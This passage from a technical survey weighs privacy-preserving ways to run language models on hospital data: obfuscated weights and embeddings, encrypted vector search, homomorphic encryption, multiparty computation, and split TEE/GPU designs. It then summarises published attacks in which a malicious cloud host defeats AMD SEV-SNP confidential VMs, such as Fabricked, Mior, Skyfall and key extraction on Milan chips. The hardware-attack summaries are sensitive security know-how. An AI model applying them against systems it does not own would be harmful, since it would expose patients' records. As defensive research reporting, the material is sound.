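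### What AloePri's privacy theorem guarantees

Lin and colleagues also prove a privacy result, using a form of differential privacy in which the distance between two prompts is the number of token swaps that turns one into the other. Suppose the client randomly replaces some tokens before applying τ, and that this step alone has a privacy budget of ε₁. With a vocabulary of *n* tokens, the budget for the whole system is

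ε = ε₁ − ε₁² / (4(*n* − 1)ε₂), if ε₁ ≤ 2(*n* − 1)ε₂

and (*n* − 1)ε₂ otherwise. The quantity ε₂ depends on the noise in the weights. Since ε is always smaller than ε₁, Lin and colleagues conclude that disguising the weights gives a stronger guarantee than disguising the data alone.

The improvement is extremely small. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the recommended noise, their formula makes ε₂ at least about 490,000. A client's starting budget of 10 would fall by less than a billionth. If the client skipped the random replacement, the bound would be about 49 billion or more, which guarantees nothing. The privacy settings that Lin and colleagues list for their experiments don't include random replacement, so the theorem can't explain why their attacks recovered so little. They say AloePri is meant for attackers with limited means, not for the worst case.

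### The results on DeepSeek

The case for AloePri therefore depends on its experiments. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, it changed the model's scores as follows:

| Test | Original model | With AloePri |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.72 | 90.67 |
| C-Eval (general knowledge, in Chinese) | 87.67 | 85.65 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 94.51 | 95.12 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 83.84 | 80.96 |
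| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.69 | 84.66 |

Lin and colleagues summarise the accuracy loss as 0 to 3.5%. Each token took 3 to 5% longer to generate, which a doctor wouldn't notice.

The privacy test on this model was a vocabulary-matching attack. The attack combines weight matrices so that some of the disguises cancel, sorts the numbers in each row to undo the shuffling, and searches the public model for matching rows. It recovered 4.80% of tokens and 1.12% of personal details such as names and phone numbers.

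The disguise protected data less well on other models, so a hospital would have to test the model it planned to use. On Qwen3-14B, the same attack recovered 25.05% of tokens but only 1.62% of personal details, perhaps because a name often consists of several tokens and the attacker needs all of them.

Lin and colleagues tried a wider set of attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, including the one by Dong and colleagues that reconstructs prompts from a model's internal states. With only the embedding noise, that attack recovered 87.14% of tokens from the attention scores. Key matrices stopped it from using the other internal states but made no difference to the attention scores. The attack stopped recovering any tokens only after Lin and colleagues also shuffled the attention heads and blocks of numbers within them. So a small omission in such a design can expose most of the prompt.

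They also concede that the disguised text is a substitution cipher. "Warfarin" becomes "bicycle" every time, so a server that collects enough prompts can count how often each word appears and compare the counts with those in ordinary medical text. In their test on Chinese medical questions, an attacker with other questions from the same collection had the right token among its 100 best guesses 16.51% of the time. An attacker with only general text did so 1.01% of the time. An attempt to decipher whole passages produced no meaningful text.

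### Changing only the input

AloePri needs a client that has the model's weights. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OSNIP*, avoid this by leaving the server's model as it is. Their client replaces each input embedding *h* with another vector *z* that meets two conditions:

- The model's predictions from *z* are almost the same as from *h*.
- The cosine similarity of *h* and *z* is close to zero, so an attacker who looks for the nearest token finds the wrong one.

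Such vectors can exist because nearly every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one. If the model ignores even a tiny fraction of possible changes to its input, some of those changes will also meet the second condition. Cao and colleagues prove this, but their proof requires the fraction to be large enough.

To find the vectors, a trusted third party trains a small network that takes *h* and the user's secret key and produces *z*. The training requires gradients from the server's model, which show how changes to the input affect the output, so the model owner must cooperate. On Qwen3-32B, average accuracy over ten tests was 74.8%, compared with 74.7% without protection, and an attacker's ten nearest guesses never included the right token. The network added about a millisecond per prompt.

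OSNIP has a serious drawback for the hospital. The server's model is unchanged and its predictions are almost the same, so it writes its answer in plain language. An operator who couldn't read the question could still read in the answer that Anna Weber stopped warfarin after a bleed. Cao and colleagues also found that the model's internal states for a disguised prompt soon come to resemble those for the original. This similarity keeps the answer accurate, but it could also help an attacker who works from those states.

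### Searching disguised embeddings

These methods protect the prompt, but the hospital also has to find the right letters. With ordinary encryption such as AES, the server can't compare embeddings, so the hospital would have to download candidates and decrypt them before measuring distances. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (2025) contrasts this with distance-comparable encryption, which lets the server compare the embeddings.

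Rotation is an easy way to get that property. If the hospital multiplies every embedding by the same secret rotation matrix *Q*, then cos(*qQ*, *dQ*) = cos(*q*, *d*), and any vector database will return the same results. But the server also learns exactly how similar every letter is to every other. Anyone who knows the original embeddings of enough stored chunks can also solve for *Q*. For embeddings of 1,536 numbers, 1,536 known chunks would normally be enough.

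Distance-comparison-preserving encryption multiplies each embedding by a secret number *s* and adds a little random noise, which makes the distances between embeddings approximate. The server can still tell which of two embeddings is closer to a third, as long as the two distances differ by more than a chosen margin β.

Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, adapted this for a retrieval system they call ppRAG. Their scheme, CAPRISE, uses different amounts of noise for documents and questions:

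document: *e*′ = *se* + λ, with ‖λ‖ < 3*s*β/8

question: *q*′ = *sq* + η, with ‖η‖ < *s*β/8

With their settings, *s* = 3 and β = 0.2, a letter at a distance of 0.5 from the question and another at 0.8 have their distances multiplied by 3, to 1.5 and 2.4. The noise can change each distance by at most 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.3, so the first letter ends up at most 1.8 away and the second at least 2.1 away, and the server ranks them correctly. If the second letter had been at 0.6, the server might have ranked them in the wrong order.

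The distance between two documents includes the larger noise twice, so the server can less reliably tell which letters resemble each other. But the noise hides only fine detail. Two distances that differ by more than 1.5β, or 0.3 here, always keep their order, and the server can still identify rough groups of similar letters.

In ppRAG, the hospital would compute the embeddings itself, disguise them, and upload them with the letters, which it would encrypt with AES. To make repeated questions harder to recognise, it would add further noise to each question and ask for more results than it needs. It would then decrypt the results, rank them again and keep the best.

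Ye and colleagues report that computing a batch of 128 embeddings took 80 milliseconds and encrypting it added 15. Their scheme encrypted 2,339 vectors a second, compared with 250 to 300 for a system based on homomorphic encryption. To test privacy, they used Vec2Text to reconstruct the original text from the embeddings and scored the match on BLEU, a scale out of 100 that rewards matching phrases. Encryption lowered the score from 83.0 to 12.4. However, about half the individual words still matched, and these could include names or drugs.

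The evidence on accuracy is thinner. Ye and colleagues don't report recall, the share of the truly closest documents that a search finds, but they calculate how many results the hospital must request to be sure of getting the right ones. In a collection of 100,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each, the hospital must request 58 results to get the best five with a little noise in the question, and 258 with more noise. With embeddings of 1,536 numbers, the higher noise level requires 982 results. They also warn that users have to tune β for each collection and embedding model.

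Searching disguised data is as fast as searching undisguised data, because the server performs the same calculation. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) measured the original scheme on 8.8 million passages at 53.4 queries a second, against 48.7 without protection, with a recall of 0.9 in both cases. But the test set the noise to zero, which would be insecure in practice. Adding noise wouldn't slow the server but would lower recall.

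The hospital still has to give the retrieved letters to a language model, and ppRAG puts them in the prompt undisguised. The hospital would need to run the model on its own computers or combine ppRAG with something like AloePri, a combination that Ye and colleagues don't test.

### What the hospital has to assume

All of these designs assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn from the data it handles. A malicious host might, for example, send the hospital a referral letter, wait for the system to index it, and then compare the letter with its disguised version. Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that known text of this kind may allow stronger attacks than the ones they tried.

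AloePri and ConjFormer also assume that the client holds the weights, which rules out models with secret weights. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model owner could send encrypted weights for the client to disguise without reading them, but they haven't built this. Even with an open model, the hospital has to handle a very large file, about 1.3 terabytes for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus at two bytes per weight. Because the altered model works only with the hospital's secret, the provider can't save money by using the same copy for other customers, as it normally would.

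The secret also has to survive repeated use. AloePri's permutation stays the same until the hospital prepares and uploads the model again, and every prompt in the meantime gives the server more text in the same code. Noise in a search has a similar weakness because, as Kermarrec and colleagues point out, a server can average it away over many questions about the same subject. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that reuse defeats a related design for protecting a model's stored attention data. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* avoids reuse by choosing a new disguise for every batch, but it needs a TEE to do so.

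Finally, without attestation, the hospital gets no proof that the server ran the right computation. A provider could compress the uploaded model to save memory, and the doctors would see only slightly worse answers. The hospital also can't check that a search on disguised embeddings returned the right letters.

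## Computing on encrypted data, and mixed designs

AloePri and similar disguises protect data only until someone thinks of a better attack. To break encryption, an attacker would have to solve a specific mathematical problem that researchers have studied for years without finding a fast method. The hospital keeps the only decryption key on its own premises, so a cloud operator who forged an AMD attestation report or attached an interposer to the memory modules would still get only ciphertext. The hospital therefore doesn't have to trust whoever made the provider's chips.

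### Homomorphic encryption

Most of the encrypted computation described here relies on a problem called learning with errors. Linear equations are easy to solve if there are enough of them. But if each answer contains a small random error and there are hundreds of unknowns, the known methods take far too long.

Here is a toy version that keeps only the last three digits of every result. The hospital's secret key is 37. To encrypt a number *m*, its software picks a random *a* and a small error *e*, and computes

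*b* = 37*a* + 100*m* + *e*

The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). With *a* = 12 and *e* = 3, the number 2 becomes (12, 647). With *a* = 31 and *e* = −2, the number 3 becomes (31, 445). The server adds the pairs and gets (43, 92), without seeing the 2, the 3 or their sum. The hospital subtracts 37 × 43 from 92, which leaves 501, and rounds to the nearest hundred to get 500, which represents the answer, 5.

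The server can also multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows, such as a model weight. Three times (12, 647) is (36, 941), which decrypts to 609, or 6 after rounding. But the error has grown from 3 to 9, and once it reaches 50 the hospital will round to the wrong number. The server can multiply two ciphertexts together too, but this is more complicated and makes the error grow faster. Before the error gets too large, the server has to perform bootstrapping, a slow procedure that reduces the error in a ciphertext without decrypting it.

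An attacker could break the toy scheme by trying a thousand keys. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, which meets the usual standard of 128-bit security. Each ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, and one operation acts on all of them at once. It uses the CKKS scheme, which gives approximate results. This suits language models because their arithmetic is already approximate.

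### Multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation splits each number into shares held by different servers, so that no single server can read it. Suppose the hospital wants to hide the value 42, again keeping only the last three digits. It picks 617 at random for one server and gives 425 to the other, because 617 + 425 = 1,042. Each share alone is a random number. To multiply the secret by 3, each server multiplies its share by 3, which gives 851 on one server and 275 on the other. The hospital adds these and gets 126.

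Multiplying two secrets *x* and *y* takes more work. In a preparation phase, the servers receive shares of random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c*. They then reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b* to each other, which gives nothing away because *a* and *b* are random, and use the identity

*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

For *x* = 4, *y* = 5, *a* = 7 and *b* = 2, this gives 14 − 6 + 21 − 9 = 20. The servers can use each set of random numbers only once, and they have to exchange messages for every such step.

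The method assumes that the servers don't collude. If they compare shares, they can read everything. The hospital would therefore want different companies to run them, preferably in different places, but distance slows the messages. *Beyond Latency* (2026), a comparison of cryptographic methods, uses a round trip of 70 milliseconds for distant servers and 0.02 milliseconds for servers on one local network. A thousand exchanges in sequence would add 70 seconds between distant servers and 0.02 seconds on the local network. *Beyond Latency* treats the local network case as optimistic, because it's hard to guarantee that servers won't collude when they are in the same place and perhaps under one provider's control.

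### Private information retrieval

Sometimes a hospital needs to hide which record it wants. Suppose a server holds four records with the values 5, 8, 2 and 9, and a doctor wants the third. Her computer encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 homomorphically and sends the four ciphertexts. The server multiplies each by its record and adds the results:

5 × 0 + 8 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 2

The server gets this 2 only in encrypted form, so it can't tell which record it has returned. This is called private information retrieval. In this simple version, the server has to process every record for every request, because skipping one would reveal that the doctor didn't want it.

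The method doesn't hide the records from the server. It would suit a public collection, such as a database of drug interactions, where only the question is sensitive. For Anna Weber's letters, the hospital would also have to encrypt the collection.

### PRAG: searching an encrypted collection

*PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) encrypts both the collection and the questions. The hospital computes an embedding for each document, encrypts it with CKKS and uploads it. The server sorts the encrypted embeddings into clusters and links similar ones within each cluster in an HNSW graph, so a search can move from neighbour to neighbour instead of checking every document. The hospital decrypts and keeps the cluster centres.

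When a doctor asks a question, her computer chooses the closest clusters and uses a local language model to write several narrower questions for each. It encrypts the embeddings of these questions and sends them to the server with the cluster numbers. The server computes encrypted similarity scores and returns the identifiers of the best matches. The hospital's software reranks the matches and retrieves their text from its own database.

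The hard part is choosing which neighbour to visit next, because a server can't tell which of two encrypted scores is larger. PRAG offers two solutions. In PRAG-I, the server replaces the comparison with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication. It uses the polynomial to blend the candidates, giving more weight to the closer ones. The protocol is least clear about how the server then finds the neighbours of a blend it can't read. At each step in PRAG-II, the server sends the encrypted scores to the hospital, which decrypts them and replies with its choice.

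Li and colleagues tested both on 100,000 samples from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, using a server with eight virtual processors and no GPU. Each search asked for ten results:

| | PRAG-I | PRAG-II |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the scores | The server, approximately | The hospital's computer, exactly |
| Recall | 72.45% | 74.45% |
| Time per search | 1.29 seconds | 7.91 seconds |
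| Data exchanged per search | 4.1 MB | 78.5 MB |
| Time to build the index | 398 seconds | 289 seconds |
| Time to add a document | 7.3 milliseconds | 5.4 milliseconds |

The searches are much faster than those of the four earlier encrypted systems in the same test, which took between 166 seconds and more than an hour, and a doctor could wait 1.29 seconds. The recall is more worrying, since a search that misses a quarter of the right documents could miss the letter about the bleed. Li and colleagues don't give the recall of the same index without encryption, but they say PRAG-II comes close to an unencrypted search. If so, the index or the embeddings cause most of the misses, and PRAG-I's approximation lowers recall by only two more points.

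The index build time of 398 seconds also needs an independent check. Li and colleagues estimate that construction takes 10 million to 100 million encrypted inner products. Even the lower number would require about 25,000 a second on eight virtual processors, which seems very fast for homomorphic encryption.

The server still sees which clusters and graph nodes each search visits. A simulated attack used this information from 10,000 queries to recover 34.7% of the graph's links, which show which documents resemble each other. PRAG can counter this by adding fake searches and periodically rebuilding the encrypted index. With 30% fake searches and a rebuild every 1,000 queries, the attack recovered 1.1% of the links, while searches took 28% longer and recall fell by about half a point. A busy hospital might run 1,000 queries in a morning, so it would have to rebuild the index often.

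PRAG's protection stops once the search is finished, although the paper describes the system as end-to-end. Like ppRAG, PRAG leaves the retrieved text readable in the prompt, so the language model needs separate protection.

### Why softmax is slow

Language models need more than addition and multiplication. To decide how much attention to pay to each earlier token, a model turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

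softmax(*x*)ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An ordinary processor does this almost instantly, but a server working on ciphertext has no exponential or division operation.

It can approximate the exponential with a polynomial if the scores stay within a known range. Division is harder because the sum varies much more. One approach is to guess the reciprocal of the sum *s* and improve the guess repeatedly:

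*y* → *y*(2 − *sy*)

If *s* is 4 and the first guess is 0.1, the next four guesses are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, approaching the right answer of 0.25. But with a sum of 20 or more, the same first guess never leads to the answer. The server can't see the sum, so it has to start with a guess small enough for the largest possible sum and run enough rounds for the smallest. Each round multiplies ciphertexts twice, so the server soon has to bootstrap.

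In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) timed the exponentials and the division for a list of 1,024 scores. CKKS alone took 44.1 seconds. TFHE, a homomorphic scheme that can look up any function in an encrypted table, took 57.9 seconds because it handles one number at a time and had to look up 1,024 exponentials. Using CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the single division took 22.2 seconds. A simple TFHE table is too coarse for the wide range of sums, so ROSETTA divides the range into segments and gives each its own table.

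Another method, used by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, is to halve the scores several times before computing softmax, then undo each halving by squaring the weights and rescaling them to add up to 1. For example, squaring turns weights of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling turns those into 0.69 and 0.31. Most layers of their model need two rounds, and the last needs five.

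All these approximations require knowing the input range in advance. Fan and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia and web text and added a 20% margin. A hospital would have to measure it again on clinical notes, because a polynomial can give very wrong values outside its range and the server can't detect the error.

### How long an encrypted answer takes

The fastest results for homomorphic encryption are for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards:

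| System | Model | Hardware | What the researchers timed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | One NVIDIA A100 | One new token | 1.61 minutes |
| ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B | One NVIDIA A100 | Apparently one new token, after 512 others | 5.18 minutes |
| THEMIS, by Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One NVIDIA H100 | One pass over a 128-token prompt | 6.1 minutes |
| A system by Park and colleagues, as listed by Fan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight NVIDIA RTX 4090s | One pass over 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 are encrypted | 85 seconds |

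At Cachemir's speed, a 100-token answer would take about two hours and 41 minutes. That is too slow for a doctor with a patient in the room, though a research department might accept it for a few short overnight jobs. The 85-second result isn't much help with retrieval, because the hospital would need to encrypt the retrieved letters as well as the question.

Cachemir's figure is also uncertain, since it is the sum of separate timings of the model's parts rather than a measurement of a whole run. ROSETTA, which shares three authors with Cachemir, reimplemented it and reported 8.16 minutes on the same type of GPU. ROSETTA doesn't explain the difference, so its improvement over Cachemir is clearer than the absolute speed of either.

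The network matters little here because the server works alone between receiving the encrypted input and returning the encrypted result. Memory matters more, since *Cachemir* puts the encrypted record of 1,024 earlier tokens at about 17 gigabytes and the weights, in the form the computation needs, at hundreds of gigabytes.

Accuracy is less of a problem. Cachemir's approximations left Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged at 8.83, and ROSETTA's raised perplexity by an average of 1.6% across five collections. Speed is improving. Fan and colleagues first adapted an older method, THOR, which took 27.5 minutes for the same prompt. They found that it spent much of its time repeatedly converting the same weights, and reusing the converted weights was a large part of how they cut the time to 6.1 minutes.

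Multiparty computation has a longer record with large models. *PUMA* (2023) claimed secure inference with LLaMA-7B in five minutes. More recent work uses function secret sharing, in which two servers receive short keys that let them evaluate a comparison with few messages. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) is 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than Sigma, the leading GPU system of this kind, and exchanges 9 to 16% less data. Those ratios are for BERT and GPT-style models and don't show how long a doctor would wait for an answer from a current model.

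### Masking a multiplication

Mixed designs are meant to avoid these delays. A TEE runs the steps that are hard to do on disguised data, such as softmax, and sends disguised inputs to an ordinary GPU for the heavy matrix multiplications. The GPU has access to the weights, but the inputs should stay hidden from it.

For example, if the input is (1, 2) and the weights are (3, 1), their product is 5. The TEE adds a random mask, (40, 70), to the input and sends (41, 72) to the GPU, which returns 41 × 3 + 72 × 1 = 195. To recover the answer, the TEE has to subtract the product of the mask and the weights, 40 × 3 + 70 × 1 = 190. Computing that takes a multiplication of the same size as the one sent to the GPU, so the TEE saves no work if it uses a fresh, fully random mask for every input. It can't send this multiplication to the GPU either, because that would reveal the mask.

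*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system that avoids this by building masks from a fixed public base. Suppose the base is (4, 7). The GPU multiplies it by the weights once, at setup, and returns 19. For each input, the TEE picks a secret number, say 10, and uses 10 × (4, 7) = (40, 70) as the mask. The correction is then 10 × 19 = 190, which takes one multiplication instead of two. A real base has many rows, but fewer than there are numbers in the input.

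This saving lets the GPU learn something about the real input. The GPU knows the base, so it can calculate 7 × 41 − 4 × 72 = −1. The mask cancels out of this sum, leaving 7 × 1 − 4 × 2, which depends only on the real input. A full-size mask would leave no such combination. Huang and colleagues prove a strong privacy bound, but it requires all the numbers in a mask to be independent, and masks built from a smaller base can't meet that condition. The evidence for Talaria is therefore mainly experimental. In their tests, it reduced an attacker's token recovery from over 97.5% to 1.34%. An attack called Collapse already targets split designs.

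Talaria runs softmax, normalisation and token selection in an SEV-SNP virtual machine, while the provider keeps the weights on its own GPUs. This also eases the conflict between the hospital and the model owner, because the hospital gets answers without receiving the model's secret weights.

### GELO: mixing tokens together

In *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, from March 2026, the TEE uses a secret invertible matrix *A* to mix the tokens in a batch with each other. It sends the GPU *AH*, where *H* has one row of numbers per token. The GPU multiplies *AH* by the weights *W* and returns *AHW*. The TEE then applies *A*⁻¹ to recover *HW*, without needing a correction term.

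Suppose two tokens have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights are again (3, 1), so the correct results are 5 and 13. The TEE sends twice the first row plus the second, (5, 8), and the sum of the two rows, (4, 6). The GPU returns 23 and 18. The TEE recovers the results by calculating 23 − 18 = 5 and 2 × 18 − 23 = 13. It chooses a new *A* for every batch, which avoids the reuse that weakens AloePri's permutation.

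GELO moves only four multiplications per layer out of the TEE, the three that produce attention's queries, keys and values and the one that processes its output. Softmax and the feed-forward steps stay inside, as do the first few layers and the last layer in full. In Llama 2 7B, the model used to test GELO, the four multiplications involve only about a third of each layer's weights, so the TEE still does most of the computation.

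GELO's overhead depends heavily on the test. In a small benchmark that passed random data between two GPUs in one machine, GELO usually took 20 to 33% longer than the same transfer without protection, and 50% longer for the largest batch. In a more realistic prototype, one RTX 3090 stood in for the TEE and sent work to three others. The prototype processed 669 input tokens a second, compared with 3,679 when the model ran locally without GELO, so it was five and a half times slower despite using three extra GPUs. GELO's designers attribute the slowdown to their unoptimised software for moving data, and the GPUs did spend very little of the time multiplying. But any split design has to move data, and nobody has yet shown that GELO can do it fast enough to be worthwhile.

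They tested three kinds of attack on the disguise:

- **Separating mixed signals.** These methods resemble those that isolate one voice in a recording of many. Against weak protection, the best-recovered tokens in large batches were almost exact. GELO therefore adds random "shield" rows to each batch. When these made up 5% of the batch and were ten times as large as ordinary rows, even the best recoveries had a cosine similarity below 0.28 with the originals.
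- **Using known tokens.** An attacker who already knew some of a batch's tokens generally recovered the others less well than one who knew none, until the attacker knew most of the batch.
- **Training a neural network.** A network with 60 million weights tried to identify which texts were in a batch. With weak shields, it gave 82% of its probability to the right texts, where chance would give 6.25%. Strong shields reduced this to about 7% on the texts used for training. A similar network failed to recover the tokens themselves.

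The results support strong shields, but they cover only the attacks that GELO's designers thought of.

### What each mixture asks the hospital to trust

*GELO* assumes a cluster with a few confidential GPUs, such as H200s, and many ordinary ones. Talaria also assumes that the provider has CVMs with GPU support. Both could help a provider that has too little confidential hardware, but not a hospital whose provider has none. An older type of TEE may also be enough. *SecureInfer* (2025) divides the work between a GPU and Intel SGX, which protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. It produced 8.44 tokens a second, or a 100-token answer in about 12 seconds, with an overhead of 2.06 times compared with the GPU alone.

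Designers can also combine cryptography with disguised data, without a TEE. According to *GELO*, the PermLLM system secret-shares the data for the matrix products and lets the user's computer calculate softmax on shuffled values. This avoids the slowest part of multiparty computation, but the user and the host must still exchange messages at every layer.

For the hospital, the most useful mixed design may be an encrypted search like PRAG's with the language model running in a CVM. An attacker who broke the CVM could read the prompts that passed through it, but not the embeddings of ten years of letters.

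| Design | What the hospital no longer has to trust | What it has to trust or assume instead |
|---|---|---|
| Talaria | The GPUs that hold the weights | The CVM and its chip maker, and masks that leave some combinations of the input exposed |
| GELO | The ordinary GPUs | The confidential GPU and its maker, and that nobody can unmix a batch |
| PermLLM | The host's hardware | That the third party who helps with preparation doesn't collude with the host |
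| Encrypted search, with the model in a CVM | The search server and its hardware | The encryption for the collection, and the CVM, GPU and their makers for each prompt |

Talaria and GELO assume an honest-but-curious operator. If the ordinary GPU returned a wrong product, the TEE would unmask it and use it, and the doctor might get a wrong answer about the warfarin. Homomorphic encryption has the same gap, since a server can run a different computation on the ciphertext and return a result that decrypts normally. A CVM with a confidential GPU gives more assurance, because the hospital can check both by attestation.

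## Whether the machine's operator can defeat the hardware

The hospital's hardware protection fails if the host can get inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) or fake its attestation report. In 2025 and 2026, researchers acting as a malicious host did both. Some of their attacks need only software control of the hypervisor and sometimes the server's BIOS. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand such attackers, so it treats these attacks as flaws and usually fixes them. Other attacks require opening the server, and AMD offers no fix for most of them.

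### Misleading the Secure Processor

When a server starts, AMD's Secure Processor fills in the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which keeps the hypervisor from altering guests' memory. It later stores each CVM's measurement and launch policy in memory that the table protects. This data crosses the Infinity Fabric, the network inside the chip that connects the processor cores, the memory and the devices. But software that AMD regards as hostile configures part of that network, and a group at ETH Zurich published four attacks in 2026 that exploit this.

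*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacked the table during startup. The BIOS gives the fabric a list of addresses that lead to devices. AMD locks a separate list of addresses that lead to memory, but if an address is on both lists, the fabric sends the data to the device. A malicious BIOS could therefore divert the Secure Processor's writes, so part of the table kept its initial zeros. None of SEV-SNP's checks detected this. The host could then forge attestation reports and turn on debugging in a CVM whose owner had forbidden it. Debugging commands decrypt memory, so the host could read and change the hospital's records.

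The BreakFAST attack misuses the Secure Processor's permission to change the settings of certain components inside the chip, a permission the hypervisor lacks. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, gave one of these components an address that overlapped the memory of a CVM they controlled, then had the Secure Processor do routine work on that memory. The Secure Processor's writes went to the component instead, which let the researchers switch off the check that keeps attached devices out of CVMs' memory. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and worked every time.

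*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) exploits data that go to the right place but are out of date. Processor cores keep recent data in caches, and the Secure Processor normally gets the newest copy from there. The hypervisor could change a setting so that the Secure Processor ignored the caches. The Secure Processor then read old values from memory, and the cores later overwrote what it had written. This let the hypervisor replace the record that holds a CVM's measurement and policy.

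*Mior* (2026) also attacks the RMP, but through a different flaw, so AMD's fix for Fabricked doesn't stop it. The researchers believe that the Secure Processor reads its writes back to check them, which would expose a write that disappeared. They therefore diverted the writes to the memory of a graphics card, which could return the expected values. The attack needs such a card, but servers built for language models usually have one. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers could read and alter a CVM's memory in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on. They also copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious machine, which then produced signed reports describing the harmless software.

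Before AMD's fixes, the host could turn debugging on after a hospital had made every recommended check. The hospital would have seen a genuine signature, the right measurement and a policy with debugging off, but its records could still have been exposed.

For Mior, the researchers modified the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked, which a remote intruder might not be able to do. But AMD's threat model includes a hostile BIOS, and a cloud operator can install any BIOS it likes.

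More attacks of this kind seem likely. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already corrupted the same table on every processor generation that supported SEV-SNP at the time. Giersfeld and colleagues treat the attacks on the fabric as one class and argue that AMD needs to change the design as well as patch each flaw.

Nobody has published a similar series about Intel TDX, but that does not show that it is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel too, but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. In November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software.

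### Reading what the processor leaves behind

*SKYFALL*, by a team at ETH Zurich and Google, describes an attack that reads data without altering anything. A processor's fastest cache has several slots where an item might be, and to save time the processor guesses the slot from a short hash of the address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the guess can be wrong. The processor soon corrects the mistake, but it may briefly compute with someone else's data, and an attacker can infer the data from the effects.

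AMD had disclosed related leaks in July 2025 and issued fixes, but the fixes missed a case. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a CVM fail to start, some of the guest's saved register data stays in the cache. The team used this to recover register values and a disk-encryption key, which in the hospital's case could expose the whole archive of letters. To get the key, they changed the test machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real host would have to stop the CVM at the right moment itself, perhaps with SEV-Step, a tool that runs a guest one step at a time.

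StackWarp exploits multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core. A host could use one half of the core to disturb the other half's stack pointer, the register that holds the address of a program's current working data, and so cause errors in the guest's program that the host can exploit. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one faulty signature was enough to recover an RSA private key. AMD has issued microcode for the flaw. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *StackWarp* that multithreading undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees. The hospital can forbid multithreading in the launch policy, with some loss of speed.

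Side channels also affect Intel's processors. AMD's *TDXRay*, a bulletin about outside research, describes a way to track a TDX machine's memory use by cache line, usually 64 bytes, as well as by 4-kilobyte page. A host could use this to learn more about which part of a search index a query read. AMD considers the same techniques known and out of scope for SEV-SNP.

### The secret behind the signatures

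To tie its attestation keys to the firmware version, an AMD chip hashes its root secret repeatedly, which gives a different secret for each version. In simplified form,

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵢ), starting from the root secret *s*₂₅₅

Firmware version 5 receives *s*₅. It can compute *s*₄ by hashing, but it can't reverse the hash to get *s*₆. Someone who breaks into version 5 therefore can't sign a report as version 6. They could sign as any version if they had the root secret.

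In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. Earlier researchers had to open the server and disturb the chip's voltage.

They began by installing old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. On Milan, AMD's signature covers the firmware in its encrypted form. An attacker who tampers with the decryption key can therefore make the Secure Processor run a different program without invalidating the signature. AMD can't correct this in existing chips because the code that checks the signature is permanent. Instead, it raised the version number, which should have left the attacker with only the oldest keys.

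Shen and Qin got past this barrier because the fuses that store the root secret can be written even though they can't be read. They could work out the secret by changing fuses and observing how the chip's keys changed. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released.

AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That reply is inadequate because the version numbers no longer confine an attacker to old keys once the attacker has the root secret. A hospital should probably stop accepting Milan processors. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have an extra check that blocks the firmware flaw, and Shen and Qin experimented only on Milan.

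AMD's names for the generations are Zen 3 for the EPYC 7003 series, Zen 4 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and Zen 5 for the 9005 series:

| Attack | What the host must control | Processors | What the researchers achieved | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 3 to Zen 5, according to AMD's list of fixes | Read and altered memory, forged reports | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
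| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Turned on debugging, forged reports | Accepted as in scope; advisory in May 2026 |
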